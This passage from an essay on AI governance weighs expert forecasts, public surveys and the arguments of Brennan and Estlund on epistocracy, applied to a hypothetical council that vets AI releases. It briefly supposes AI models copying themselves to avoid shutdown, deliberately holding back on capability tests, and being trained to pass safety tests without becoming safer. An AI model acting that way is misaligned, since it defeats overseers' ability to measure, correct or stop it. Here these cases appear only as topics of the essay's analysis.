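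The outside reviewers also have ties to AI companies. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research centre with some of them. He argues that an accountant this close to a client would probably have to give up the audit. This is a good reason to give METR's agreement with Anthropic less weight than agreement from a reviewer without such ties. But METR's agreement still has some value, because it has publicly disagreed with Anthropic several times and so doesn't simply repeat Anthropic's views.

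### Track records

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. An ordinary person in 2000 could not have predicted whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether the astronomers were right. Novices can check forecasts about AI benchmarks in a similar way, and much sooner.

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 people. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes one group as experts in fields such as AI or nuclear war and the other as "superforecasters", generalists who had predicted short-term events unusually well. The organisers rewarded accuracy and also persuasive reasoning, which they hoped would bring the groups closer together, but their forecasts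 about AI remained far apart. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well overall. On AI, though, both groups had expected too little progress, and superforecasters were further off. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had given an 8.6% chance of happening by then and superforecasters 2.3%. According to the institute's summary of the results, experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to the outcomes on that and three other AI benchmarks, and superforecasters 9.7%.

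The experts thus have the better record on AI capabilities, but it is short. All four results depended largely on whether language models would improve faster than expected, so they are closer to one test than to four. Anyone who always predicted rapid progress would have scored well, whether or not their reasons were good. The results also do not show who is right about extinction, because the best short-term forecasters did not differ noticeably from the others in their views about the long-term risk.

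The Forecasting Research Institute later studied what would change the minds of 22 experts and forecasters who disagreed about AI. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptical group 0.12%. Together they looked for events before 2030 that would move their estimates most, such as an independent evaluator finding that an AI could copy itself, gain resources and avoid being shut down. Even learning the answer to that question, one of the best they found, would on average close only about 5% of the gap. The groups disagreed partly about timing. Over the next thousand years, their estimates of the chance that AI would severely harm humanity were much closer, at 40% and 30%.

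The Forecasting Research Institute has begun to collect a better record through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which compares AI experts with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a June 2026 round in which the institute repeated a question from the first round, in 2025, about AI's effect on society by 2040. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the next round, which covered catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity, smaller AI accidents, losses from cybercrime, and when a major government will restrict the release of a model. The outcomes of the smaller events should show within a few years whether anybody is good at forecasting harm and government action, which the benchmark questions could not show.

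The panel's first report contained a mistake that shows why published methods matter. One question asked panelists to predict how the panel would later judge the speed of AI progress, but the report treated their answers as the probabilities of the different speeds. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected this after readers objected, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*. Readers could spot the mistake because they had the exact wording of the question. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can check the redacted evidence on acceleration in this way.

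### Experts and the public

The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 US-based experts found through AI conferences. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public.

Whether an effect is positive depends on values as well as facts, so the experts' views don't show that the public is ignorant and should defer to them. The experts had also chosen careers in AI, and they disagreed among themselves, with 63% of the men but only 36% of the women expecting a positive effect. Since most people in the field are men, its average opinion depends partly on who enters it.

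Pew's question about jobs was more factual. Among the public, 64% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years, compared with 39% of the experts. But speaking at AI conferences doesn't show that someone can forecast employment, so this gap is weak evidence that the public is wrong. Pew surveyed the public again in June 2025, without a matching group of experts, and found that 50% were more concerned than excited about AI, while 10% were more excited than concerned.

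In the early rounds of the newer forecasting panel, experts predicted much faster AI progress than the public did, but slower progress than the leaders of the AI companies did. Even the experts in the 2022 tournament had predicted too little progress, so a layperson has some reason to move towards the experts' view on this point. Most of the panel's public members had been especially engaged participants in earlier research, so they are not quite typical of the public, although the institute weighted their answers to match the US population.

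### Which questions merit deference

| Factual question | How far to defer today |
|---|---|
| How a current model works and performs on ordinary tasks | Largely, to the people who build and test it, especially when others can repeat the tests |
| Whether a model can do a particular dangerous task | Largely if testers show that it can; much less if they report that it can't |
| How fast AI will improve in the next year or two | More to AI specialists than to generalists, but with a wide margin for surprise |
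| What AI will do to jobs, politics or crime | Not to AI researchers as such; some weight to people who study those subjects |
| Whether a proposed rule would work | Little to model builders; more to people with experience of similar rules |
| How likely AI is to cause a catastrophe this century | To nobody's single figure |

In the second row, one success proves that a model can do something, but a failure may only mean that the testers used a poor method or that the model held back.

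Nobody has the kind of track record on catastrophe that Goldman recommends checking, and nobody may have one in time to help. That is no reason to treat the probability of catastrophe as zero. A large share of the people who know the technology best put it at 10% or more, and a decision-maker who wants to ignore them needs a reason to think it is much lower. LeCun's confidence is not a good enough reason, and neither is Yampolskiy's confidence a good enough reason to act as though disaster were certain.

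## Brennan's case for giving more power to the competent

The philosopher Jason Brennan argues for giving knowledgeable people more power on the grounds that everyone has a right not to have incompetent people make momentous decisions for them. He thinks a system that gives every adult an equal vote violates that right.

### From the jury to the electorate

In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), Brennan imagines three juries that have each convicted someone. One ignored the evidence, one relied on bizarre conspiracy theories, and one convicted a man for being a Muslim. Brennan thinks that no government may enforce such verdicts and that the defendants have no duty to accept them. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he compares the right to competent government with the right to a fair trial. The book adds two more juries, one that can't follow the case and one that has taken bribes (Kogelmann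 2022, *Finding the Epistocrats*).

Brennan draws a general rule from these cases, the competence principle. It is unjust to take people's life, liberty or property, or to significantly alter their prospects, by force or threats of force if an incompetent or morally unreasonable body made the decision. It is also unjust if a generally competent body made that particular decision badly. A defendant whom a jury convicts carelessly can complain even if the same jury decided every other case well.

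The principle concerns how people decide, so a correct answer doesn't excuse a bad method. Brennan imagines a doctor who prescribes whatever drug a witch doctor picks by reading alphabet soup. Even if the drug turns out to be the right one, the doctor has wronged the patient by exposing them to a serious risk.

The rest of the argument runs as follows:

1. Governments, like juries, impose high-stakes decisions by force, so the competence principle applies to them.
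2. Voters choose who governs, and they choose for children, foreigners and everyone who voted the other way, so it applies to voters too.
3. Many voters are ignorant, irrational or morally unreasonable.
4. Universal suffrage with no test of competence therefore wrongs the people it governs.

Brennan argues that an ignorant voter wrongs others, even though a single vote almost never changes a result. He reasons that each voter still holds a small share of power over others, and that a jury would lose its authority if some of its members turned out to be racists.

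In answer to Estlund's expert/boss fallacy, Brennan claims only that the incompetent should not rule. He doesn't conclude that epistocracy would be fully just, and he grants for the sake of argument that reasonable people could object to any test of competence. But they could also object to voting ages, which shut out some well-informed 17-year-olds. Brennan thinks a good voter exam would be about as unjust as a voting age, while universal suffrage is about as unjust as enforcing the verdicts of juries known to be incompetent, which would make the exam the smaller injustice.

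The comparison with juries is weaker than Brennan suggests. His imaginary jurors admit how they reached their verdict, but nobody can establish how millions of voters reached theirs. Also, the usual remedy for a bad verdict is a new trial with another jury drawn from the general population. Courts do dismiss individual jurors for bias or incapacity, but they don't restrict jury service to people who have passed a law exam.

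### What voters know

Gibbons (2022), in *Is Epistocracy Irrational?*, summarises decades of studies that found most voters ignorant of basic political facts. They often don't know who represents them, which politicians enacted a law or what the candidates propose. Brennan relies on several studies that found more than ignorance. The economist Bryan Caplan found that voters make systematic errors about which economic policies would serve their own aims. Andrew Healy found that voters punish incumbents for bad weather.

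The political scientist Scott Althaus estimated what Americans would want if they had full political knowledge but the same age, income and other demographic traits. He found that their preferences would differ systematically from their actual ones. Voters' mistakes that lean one way do not cancel out in a big electorate, whereas random ones largely might.

Brennan infers from Caplan and Althaus that voters may choose worse than they would at random. Althaus's result shows only that knowledge changes what people want, and people who know more may still want the wrong things.

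Voters are ignorant partly because they have little to gain from learning more. Suppose the better candidate would be worth $10,000 to a voter who has one chance in 10 million of deciding the election. Her vote is then worth a tenth of a cent to her, too little to justify an evening's reading. Brennan says the incentive is just as weak for altruists, but that seems doubtful. If the voter also counts a $10,000 benefit to each of 100 million other people, her vote is worth $100,000.

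People can accept this evidence without wanting an epistocracy. The legal scholar Ilya Somin writes in Reason that he and Caplan would deal with political ignorance by limiting the power of government rather than giving more of it to a small elite. For frontier AI, that remedy would leave most decisions with the companies that make them now.

### How the power would shift

In *Against Democracy*, an article in The National Interest, Brennan describes several forms of epistocracy. The simplest is a voter exam, which could use questions from the US citizenship test or from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. Anyone who failed could study and try again.

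Under plural voting, a version of Mill's scheme, everyone keeps one vote, and those who pass the exam get more. If passing gives someone two extra votes, 30 people who pass can outvote 70 who don't, by 90 votes to 70.

Brennan suggests deciding what the exam covers by an ordinary democratic vote. He thinks people know in the abstract what a competent voter should know, even if they lack that knowledge themselves.

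The enfranchisement lottery selects voters without an exam. López-Guerra (2021), in *Democrats, Epistocrats, and the Enfranchisement Lottery*, explains that a draw before each election would limit the vote to a random sample of citizens. They would then have to learn about the candidates, perhaps in groups like juries, before they could vote. Since the sample has the same make-up as the whole electorate, the lottery favours no group, and nobody has to be told they are unfit to take part.

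Brennan doubts that a few days of discussion would be enough, because most undergraduates still don't understand basic microeconomics after studying it for a semester. López-Guerra replies that voters don't need to know why a policy would work, only whether it probably would. For instance, 50 randomly chosen economics professors could score each candidate's economic claims. In 2017, only 2% of a standing panel of economists, weighted by confidence, agreed that a Republican tax reform would lead to growth. A voter can understand that result in seconds. This works well where specialists largely agree, but a similar panel on AI catastrophe would disagree too widely to help.

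Government by simulated oracle is a way to estimate what the public would choose if it were better informed. Everyone votes, takes a short test and gives details such as age, race and income. Officials then count each group's votes as though all its members had voted like those who passed the test.

A town of 1,000 people might vote on an AI law. Group A has 600 members, of whom 300 pass the test, and 60% of those 300 support the law. Group B has 400 members, of whom 40 pass, and 25% of those 40 support it. If only people who passed could vote, the law would win by 190 votes to 150. The simulated oracle applies the level of support among those who passed to each whole group, which gives 360 votes from Group A and 100 from Group B, so the law loses by 460 to 540. This correction keeps Group A from gaining extra influence through its higher pass rate. But it also lets 40 people speak for 400,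 and those 40 may differ from the rest of Group B in ways other than knowledge.

### A council with a veto over AI law

In another of Brennan's proposals, citizens elect a legislature as usual, but a council of people who have passed a demanding exam can veto its laws. The council can't make laws, issue regulations or appoint anyone.

Suppose the United States had such a council for frontier AI, whose members had passed an exam in machine learning, security and regulation. Congress bans the release of any model that hasn't passed a certain safety test. The council finds that developers could easily train a model to pass the test without making it safer, so it vetoes the law. It may be right about the test, but companies still decide for themselves which models to release. A council that can only block laws can protect people from bad legislation but not from a company's bad decisions.

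The council could instead have a veto over model releases. It could then stop a dangerous model, but it would be giving orders to private companies, which is a greater power than Brennan proposes.

Brennan says that anyone who accepts courts striking down laws should accept the council too. Vandamme points out that judges have to justify their decisions by a constitution that others wrote, while the council could reject a law on any ground its members thought wise. He also expects that the more power the council has, the harder lobbyists will try to capture it. He would accept a council that reports on proposed laws and leaves the decision to voters or their representatives. In AI policy, that would keep much of the benefit of the members' knowledge, since they could still tell Congress publicly that its safety test was easy to cheat.

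### Limited epistocracy

The philosopher Anne Jeffrey (not the Jeffrey who replied to Rudner) makes a narrower proposal in *Limited Epistocracy and Political Inclusion*. She would leave elections alone and give power to specialised institutions, each within its own field. Such an institution has the best available knowledge of a subject that isn't mainly political, such as public health, and outsiders could not work out that knowledge for themselves. It has a right to be believed on that subject and can issue orders that the state enforces.

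One of Jeffrey's examples is disaster relief in the United States. The federal relief agency, FEMA, has to wait for a president or governor to declare an emergency. She imagines merging it with the National Weather Service, so that the forecasters' own finding of an emergency would start the relief effort.

Jeffrey doesn't discuss AI, but her approach suits it better than a test for voters does. An election covers hundreds of issues, and few voters choose a candidate because of that candidate's views on AI. A specialised institution could concentrate on one question, such as whether an AI model would help a novice make a biological weapon. If its tests showed that the model would, the company would have to stop the release without waiting for a minister to agree.

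Whether this would be an epistocracy depends on where the institution gets its power. Jeffrey counts an agency as democratic if its authority comes from elected officials. In a limited epistocracy, the institution's orders would bind people because of its expertise, even if no elected body had approved them. Her main existing example, the World Trade Organization, doesn't clearly fit, because its members agreed by treaty to let it settle their disputes.

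An AI institute seems to have little to gain from this stronger kind of authority. A legislature could give it secure funding, protect its staff from dismissal and write the automatic stop into law. The institute would then act quickly and fairly independently, and the legislature could still change the rules if the institute performed badly.

Jeffrey also assumes that the public broadly agrees on who the experts are and that the institution knows more than anyone else. An AI institute could meet those conditions when it measures what a model can do, provided companies gave it full access. It couldn't when estimating the chance of a catastrophe this century, because nobody has a good record on such questions.

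Jeffrey leaves values to the citizens. Climate scientists can say how much flights warm the planet, but they have no standing to tell people to care more about the climate than about poverty. She wants an institution's orders to offer several ways of complying, so that people with different values can choose differently. An AI institute could let a hospital use either a weaker model or a stronger one with extra checks. Orders about releasing a model would be harder to write this way. The institute could let a company choose between delay and stricter safeguards, but everyone else would have to live with the risk of the company's choice.

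### Do informed voters choose better?

People who know more about politics are often more partisan. Gibbons describes experiments by the political scientists Milton Lodge and Charles Taber in which better-informed people were more likely to seek out arguments for their own side and to spend time attacking the other side's arguments. Their beliefs also moved further apart. The philosopher Michael Hannon and the political theorist Paul Gunn conclude that an epistocracy might replace ignorant voters with biased ones. In *Against Epistocracy* (2019), Gunn adds that social scientists often disagree with one another, so their errors could do as much damage as those of voters.

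Brennan complained in *Paul Gunn's Forthcoming Hatchet Job in Critical Review* (2019) that Gunn attributed views to him that he never held. *Against Democracy*, a review of Brennan's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that he calls uninformed citizens "hobbits" and informed but tribal ones "hooligans", and counts both as incompetent. But the exams he suggests mostly test knowledge, so they would exclude the hobbits but admit many of the hooligans.

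Gibbons offers a better defence. The experiments may not have studied the sort of people an epistocracy would empower, and open-mindedness may matter less than the critics think. An epistocracy could also use tests that screen out irrational people, or give experts more influence only on subjects where this has worked before. The first reply doesn't help Brennan much, because Lodge and Taber picked out informed people with a general test of political knowledge, which is close to what he proposes for voters.

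*Educating for Democracy in a Partisan Age* describes an experiment that supports the critics on one point. When 2,101 people aged 15 to 27 judged the accuracy of online posts, their answers depended more on whether they agreed with a post than on whether it was accurate. Those who knew more about politics did no better than the others, but those who had received media literacy education did do better.

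None of this shows that democracy makes better decisions than an epistocracy would. Gibbons says the only real test is to try both and compare the results. Brennan similarly suggested starting with a voter exam in one American state.

### Who writes the test, and who passes it

A governing party could write the voter exam so that its opponents' supporters failed. Officials in the American South used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting until Congress suspended such tests there in 1965. Brennan accepts that parties and interest groups would try to capture the exam. He hopes citizens would watch it closely, because attempts to take away people's votes make them angry. He also notes that interest groups try to rig democracies too.

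The lottery has a similar weakness, since whoever prepares the voters' information could slant it. López-Guerra replies that a voter exam is just as easy to slant and that some countries could protect either system. Somin (2019), in *The Promise and Peril of Epistocracy*, suspects that we lack the knowledge to make epistocracy work well. An exam on frontier AI would be especially open to capture, because many of the people able to write it work for AI companies or hope to.

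The people who pass would also be unrepresentative. Brennan expects that in the United States even an exam he designed himself would at first favour white, educated, well-off men, which he blames on earlier injustice. He says that requiring surgeons to have medical degrees isn't unjust, even if some groups have had less chance to get into medical school. But surgeons don't decide how to divide public money between their own group and others. Relatedly, Estlund worries that those who pass might share unnoticed biases.

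Groups that rarely vote still benefit from having the right to vote. In the 2020 US election, 70.9% of eligible white voters voted, compared with 58.4% of eligible non-white voters. Kogelmann argues that politicians still have to be careful with a group that votes less, because it might vote in large numbers next time. People who can't vote because they failed an exam pose no such threat. The simulated oracle would partly solve this problem by giving each group its full weight.

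Kogelmann's main objection is that an exam can't test whether people want to do right, because selfish people would lie. Looking for outward signs of good character would work only briefly, because if volunteering earned people a vote, some would volunteer just to get one, and it would no longer indicate good character. The same problems apply to an AI council, where an exam can show that a candidate understands model evaluations, but not that she will resist a well-paid job offer from a company she is judging.

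General political knowledge is a poor guide to competence on AI. López-Guerra observes that competence depends on the task. A mathematician from MIT, for example, is no better at adding single digits than anyone with basic training. A voter may know how the Senate works but not what a safety evaluation can show. Adding AI questions to the voter exam would favour engineers, who may know little about employment or war.

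Some voters can also choose sensibly while knowing little themselves. Brennan himself gives the example of Sally, who knows nothing about the candidates but follows her clever and reasonable sister. She would probably fail an exam. *Not so Ignorant After All* similarly defends voters by arguing that metaknowledge, or knowledge about knowledge, matters more than knowledge itself. For AI, knowing which evaluators are independent of the companies may be more useful to a voter than knowing how to train a model.

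### Whether today's decision-makers pass

Brennan applies the competence principle to police officers, judges, officials and politicians as well as to voters. A legislature would violate it by passing a sweeping AI law without looking at the evidence, even if the law turned out well. The principle offers less basis for criticizing a legislature that never acts, because it covers only decisions imposed by force.

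The principle also doesn't cover company executives, because releasing a model doesn't force anyone to obey. But Brennan's main reason for the principle is that nobody should expose others to undue risk by making momentous decisions carelessly. That reason also applies to a company whose model could kill people who have never used it. Force isn't necessary for this kind of wrong, since the doctor who consulted the witch doctor wronged his patient without using any.

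By this standard, executives do well on technical knowledge but less well in other respects. A court would not let someone with a large shareholding in a company sit on the jury at its trial, yet executives with such holdings decide whether their own company's models are safe enough to release. Their methods can also fall short, as Anthropic's staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6 did. The company's conclusion was probably right, but on Brennan's view a correct verdict doesn't make up for reaching it carelessly. His argument therefore gives little support to the view that frontier AI should be left to the companies because they know the most about it.

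The competence principle doesn't specify who should decide instead, and it doesn't imply that ill-informed legislators must let experts decide. López-Guerra points out that parents can make a competent decision about surgery for a child's brain tumour without being neurologists, if they consult several good ones. Legislators could become competent to decide about AI in the same way, if they have advisers who don't depend on the companies and if they are willing to listen to those advisers.

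## Estlund's case that knowing better gives no right to rule

Brennan wants to keep power from people who know too little, but a bolder epistocrat would give it to the people who know most. Such an epistocrat might propose a council of twelve leading AI scientists, chosen by other AI scientists. No company could release a frontier model without the council's approval, the courts would enforce its decisions, and neither voters nor the legislature could overrule it. Its members would understand the technology far better than any elected body does. Estlund argues that their expertise would give them no right to decide, even if they made better decisions than anyone else.

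### The three tenets

Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, divides the argument for epistocracy into three tenets:

1. **Truth:** some political decisions are better than others, by standards that don't depend on the procedure that produced them.
2. **Knowledge:** a relatively small number of people know those standards better than others do.
3. **Authority:** their better knowledge justifies giving them political authority over everyone else.

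Many democrats attack the truth tenet or the knowledge tenet. Estlund grants both and rejects the authority tenet.

Estlund uses "true" in a modest sense, in which "Sex discrimination is unjust" is true simply if sex discrimination is unjust. Someone who denied truth even in this sense would have to say that no law is better than another except in how it was made. Civil rights campaigners would then be confused in thinking that they were working for something right. A critic could complain that a legislature broke its own rules when it approved a dangerous AI model, but not that it made a bad decision.

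The knowledge tenet is modest too. Nearly everyone thinks that some people's political judgment is much worse than other people's. The tenet doesn't require anyone to be infallible or born wiser, and people needn't agree on who the wise are. Upbringing and education affect political judgment, and people can deserve equal respect even if some of them judge better than others.

But the tenet concerns what ought to be done, while AI scientists are mostly experts on what a model can do. The council would satisfy it only if its members were also unusually good at weighing risks to life against benefits. Even if they were, Estlund's argument would still apply.

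### From expert to boss

Estlund challenges anyone who commits the expert/boss fallacy, which is to infer that someone should rule because they know better, by asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Return of the Philosopher King?*, Brennan agrees that this inference is a mistake.

Unlike a patient who refuses an operation, a company that releases a dangerous model puts strangers at risk, so it has a duty not to release one. But this duty comes from the danger, and the company would have it even without the council. The council's authority makes a difference when the council is wrong. Suppose it forbids a harmless model, and the company has good evidence that the model is harmless. If the council has authority, the company must still hold the model back. The members' skill explains why such mistakes would be rare, but not why the company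 should obey when they happen.

Estlund recognises that naming the fallacy doesn't refute the epistocrat, who can make the argument valid by adding the authority tenet as a premise. To show that the tenet is false, Estlund needs a principle that explains why knowledge isn't enough to justify authority.

### Whose agreement counts

Estlund's qualified acceptability requirement holds that political power is legitimate only if it has a justification acceptable to every qualified point of view. He adapts the idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who extended religious toleration to disagreements about philosophy and morals. Estlund says that even if the pope knew God's will, a state could not use Catholic doctrine to justify coercing atheists. The full requirement applies to enforcing commands, and a weaker version applies to the duty to obey them.

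"Qualified" means roughly "reasonable", and Estlund leaves most of the boundary unspecified. A person who thinks his own race should rule the others holds a disqualified view, so his objections carry no weight. But a view can be mistaken and still be qualified, as the atheist's would be if the pope were right.

Some critics think that everybody's objections should count. Estlund replies that a racist could then defeat a law protecting black people's right to vote. He admits that this doesn't settle the matter, because even an irrational refusal is sometimes final. For example, nobody may have sexual contact with a person who refuses it, however bad their reasons. But if every objection to a law had that force, almost no law would be legitimate. Other critics think that only true objections should count. Estlund answers that what matters is whether an objection can defeat a justification,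 and the atheist's case suggests that some false ones can.

The council would face many objections from reasonable people. Some might say that scientists who have built their careers at AI companies are too fond of the technology, or that those who specialize in catastrophes are too quick to expect one. An economist could ask why nobody on the council studies employment. These objections count if they are reasonable, even if they are wrong. Leading experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe anywhere from almost zero to 99%, so it is hard to call doubts about any particular twelve of them unreasonable.

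Not every doubt deserves this protection. If a model repeatedly gives testers working instructions for a nerve agent, denying that it can do so isn't a reasonable objection. The council could therefore be acceptable to everyone as a source of some test results, but not as the body that decides how much danger the public must live with.

### Why equal votes escape the objection

Estlund calls claims that some citizens are politically wiser than others "invidious comparisons". He thinks no such claim can meet the requirement, so none can justify giving those citizens more power. The obvious reply is that reasonable people can also doubt the wisdom of majorities, yet the losing side in every vote has to obey the winners.

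Estlund agrees that democracy must satisfy the requirement, but he thinks unequal power needs an extra justification. If 60 of 100 voters support an AI law, the other 40 have to obey it, but each of the 100 has one vote, and any of the 40 may be on the winning side next time. Under the council, the same twelve people decide every time because somebody has judged them wiser. Other citizens can ask, as Estlund (2009) puts it in *Reply to Commentators*, "why them and not me?" That question doesn't have to be answered for a majority, because nobody picked its members in advance.

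The philosopher Yuval Eylon objected that a stable majority can dominate a minority just as thoroughly. Estlund replies that repeated losses are not unjust in themselves, since few people think a small party of theocrats should sometimes win. A majority becomes a tyranny when it makes laws that treat the minority unjustly. By this reasoning, researchers who warned of an AI disaster and lost every vote could complain that the decisions were bad, but not merely that they kept losing.

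Estlund's default is that nobody has a particular power over others unless someone can justify it. This default is not entirely neutral for AI releases, because if the council has no authority and the legislature does nothing, the companies go on deciding what risks everyone else faces. Estlund's argument against the council therefore doesn't justify leaving things as they are.

### Biases that nobody has identified

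Estlund considers Mill's plan to give educated people extra votes the most formidable epistocratic proposal. He accepts that education improves judgment, but points out that educated people may share other traits that make it worse. American college graduates, for instance, were once overwhelmingly white, male, wealthy and Christian. Landa and Pevnick (2019) call this the demographic objection, and they call reasonable doubt about who is wise the disagreement objection. They say most democratic theorists think the two objections together make epistocracy impossible to justify.

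A shared bias could cancel the benefit of education. Suppose an ordinary panel makes the right decision 55% of the time. An educated panel is right 65% of the time on most questions, but on one question in five a shared bias always leads it to the wrong answer. The educated panel is then right only 52% of the time overall (0.8 × 65%), which is worse than the ordinary panel.

Mill's supporters could adjust the educated group for race, sex and income, much as Brennan's simulated oracle does. Estlund thinks that reasonable people could still worry about biases that nobody has identified. He considers a literacy test for voters whose results show no detectable effect of race, class, sex or religion. Most people would still object to it, and he thinks the possibility of unknown biases best explains why they would be right. He admits that he has no further argument for this.

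The council's members would share some traits. Most might well be men, and in Pew's survey of experts, men were more optimistic about AI than women. A quota could correct for that, but not for a habit nobody has thought to measure, such as growing used to a risk after working with it for years.

### Better than a coin toss

Proceduralists hold that a fair procedure gives decisions authority, whatever their quality. On this view, a vote binds people simply because everyone had an equal say. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, objects that tossing a coin is just as fair, since everyone is equally unable to change the result, and costs much less than an election. Hardly anyone would accept laws made by coin toss, presumably because people expect voters to use some intelligence.

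Estlund's own view, epistemic proceduralism, requires a political procedure to be fair and its decisions to meet a modest standard of quality. It holds that democratic laws have authority because the procedure that produces them tends to reach right decisions. That procedure must do better than chance, and better than any other procedure that all qualified points of view could accept.

Estlund's model is the jury trial. A jailer may not free a prisoner he thinks is innocent, and neighbours may not punish a man the jury acquitted. Within limits, the verdict binds them even if it is wrong, but it wouldn't if juries decided by tossing coins. Estlund bases this authority on how reliable the jury system is, whereas Brennan's competence principle voids a verdict if that particular jury decided it badly.

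Estlund doesn't claim that democracy is the most accurate system. Suppose the council would be right about 80% of releases, a well-advised legislature about 65% and a coin flip about 50%. If reasonable people could doubt the council's superiority, he would choose the legislature and accept 15 more mistakes in every 100 decisions. Those mistakes could do much more harm in AI than in most other subjects, because a legislature can repeal most bad laws but can't undo a catastrophe.

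Estlund uses an idea he calls normative consent to explain why citizens have a duty to obey a government they never agreed to. Suppose Anna has often helped Ben and now badly needs help clearing her garage. Ben would be wrong to refuse to work under her direction. Estlund thinks Ben can't escape the duty by wrongly refusing, so Anna has authority over the job, although she has no right to force him to do it. Similarly, it would be wrong to refuse the authority of a democracy that everyone can see has some tendency to make just laws. The council's supporters might say it would be just as wrong to refuse protection from a catastrophe, but refusing isn't clearly wrong if a person can reasonably doubt that the council would protect people better than a democracy would.

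Estlund is unsure whether real voters will ever behave as well as his theory requires, though he thinks they could. He expects democracies to be fairly good at avoiding what he calls primary bads, such as war, famine, epidemics and genocide. A disaster caused by AI might well belong on that list, but democracies have no record of preventing one. If a legislature's way of making AI decisions were no better than chance, those decisions would have no authority on Estlund's theory. He therefore has reason to want legislators to hear from the scientists on the imaginary council, though he wouldn't let the scientists rule.

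### Brennan's reply

Brennan says he never needed the authority tenet, because he argues only for keeping power from the incompetent. He calls this the anti-authority tenet.

But somebody has to hold the power that others lose. If an exam excludes 60 of 100 voters, the remaining 40 rule all 100, and the 60 can still ask why. Brennan has to answer that the 40 are more competent, which is an invidious comparison. His reply helps the council even less. If every legislator were incompetent to decide about AI, that would be a reason to take the decision away from them, but not to give it to these twelve scientists rather than to other scientists or a better-advised legislature.

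Brennan's second reply is that a good exam would still be the smaller injustice. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, he accepts the acceptability requirement but adds that democracy may violate it too, since a reasonable person can object to letting incompetent people make momentous decisions. Democracy might then fail both his test and Estlund's. He also rejects Estlund's complaint that unequal voting puts some people permanently under the rule of others, because almost anyone who tried hard enough could pass the exam. He says the demographic objection applies equally to voting ages, since adults may share biases that children don't, such as a willingness to leave large public debts to the next generation.

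The comparison with voting ages is weak because nearly everyone who is too young to vote will be able to vote later, while some people might fail the exam all their lives. Brennan is more convincing when he says that reasonable people can object to incompetent democracy. Someone can reasonably object to uninformed legislators making decisions about a technology that could kill her, and telling her that everyone has an equal vote doesn't answer that objection.

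Estlund and Brennan disagree partly because they have different aims. Estlund wants to explain how a democracy could be fully just, while Brennan wants to choose between two flawed systems. Someone choosing between a careless legislature and a possibly biased council faces Brennan's problem. They would need to know how each performs, and Brennan admits that nobody yet has that kind of evidence about voter exams.

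### Does the requirement rule out extra votes?

In *Estlund on Epistocracy*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2012) argues that the requirement doesn't exclude plural voting. Education may correlate with helpful traits as well as harmful ones. If educated people in some country were less racist than everyone else, that would strengthen the case for giving them extra votes.

He gives a similar answer to the worry about unknown biases. Any voting system must give people either equal or unequal votes, and an electorate with equal votes may have unknown biases too. An objection that applies just as well to the only alternative can't be a good reason to reject a proposal. Mulligan argues more broadly, in *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason*, that Estlund's objections would defeat democracy and every other plausible political system along with epistocracy.

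In his reply to Eylon, Estlund had already defended majority rule against a similar worry. He pointed out that women, black people and other oppressed groups have often won better treatment through majority rule, with help from people outside those groups. But he wasn't sure whether reasonable people could still doubt that democracy does better than choosing laws at random.

Lippert-Rasmussen seems right that the mere possibility of unknown biases can't decide between equal and unequal votes. Supporters of equal voting still have the advantage of not having to claim that any citizen is wiser than another. But if that is what matters, the objection to plural voting is that it treats people unequally, which would apply even if the voters with extra votes were perfectly unbiased.

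Lippert-Rasmussen's other example is a country where almost everyone is a Nazi. Estlund would disqualify the Nazis' objections, so his requirement wouldn't prevent the few decent citizens from ruling. This extreme case shows that whether the requirement excludes epistocracy depends on who counts as qualified. Lippert-Rasmussen also describes milder forms of epistocracy, in which judges might have extra votes on criminal justice and teachers on schools. Under such a system, AI scientists could have extra votes in a referendum on AI, and other groups would outvote them on other subjects. Scientists who also decided what risk was acceptable would still have to explain why their values should count for more.

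His own reason for doubting that expertise always justifies power is that people may cooperate less with rulers they had no part in choosing. Suppose the council's AI policy would be worth 100 points if everyone complied, but resistance reduces its value to 60. A legislature picks a policy worth 80, and people follow it. The legislature gets a better result even though it chose a worse policy. Whether this would happen with AI depends on how companies and the public reacted, so this argument can't rule out a council in advance.

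### What supports the requirement itself?

The philosopher David Enoch complained that Estlund gives little argument for the requirement beyond answering objections to it. Estlund largely concedes this. His positive case appeals to toleration, which he takes to mean that people shouldn't use the state to command others who hold reasonable and conscientious views unless they can offer a justification those others could accept. He also has no general theory of which views are qualified. He replies that every argument starts from some premise that has no further support, and that people can judge particular cases without a general theory.

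That is a fair reply to someone who already finds the requirement plausible. It works less well against someone who rejects it, because Estlund says the requirement must satisfy its own test. Someone might think that preventing human extinction matters more than whether everyone could accept the way it is done, and so support the council if it reduced the risk even slightly. If her view is qualified, the requirement isn't acceptable to all qualified points of view and fails by its own standard. Estlund must therefore count her view as disqualified, at least on this point, though she seems much more reasonable than the racists he had in mind.

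### Raz, Viehoff and the problem of finding the expert

Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, argues against epistocracy without relying on this requirement. He starts from a theory that seems to favor experts. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that authority normally has to serve the people under it. On his view, a person has authority over someone who would act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following her orders than by using their own judgment. Her orders then replace their own weighing of those reasons, rather than being one more reason to weigh.

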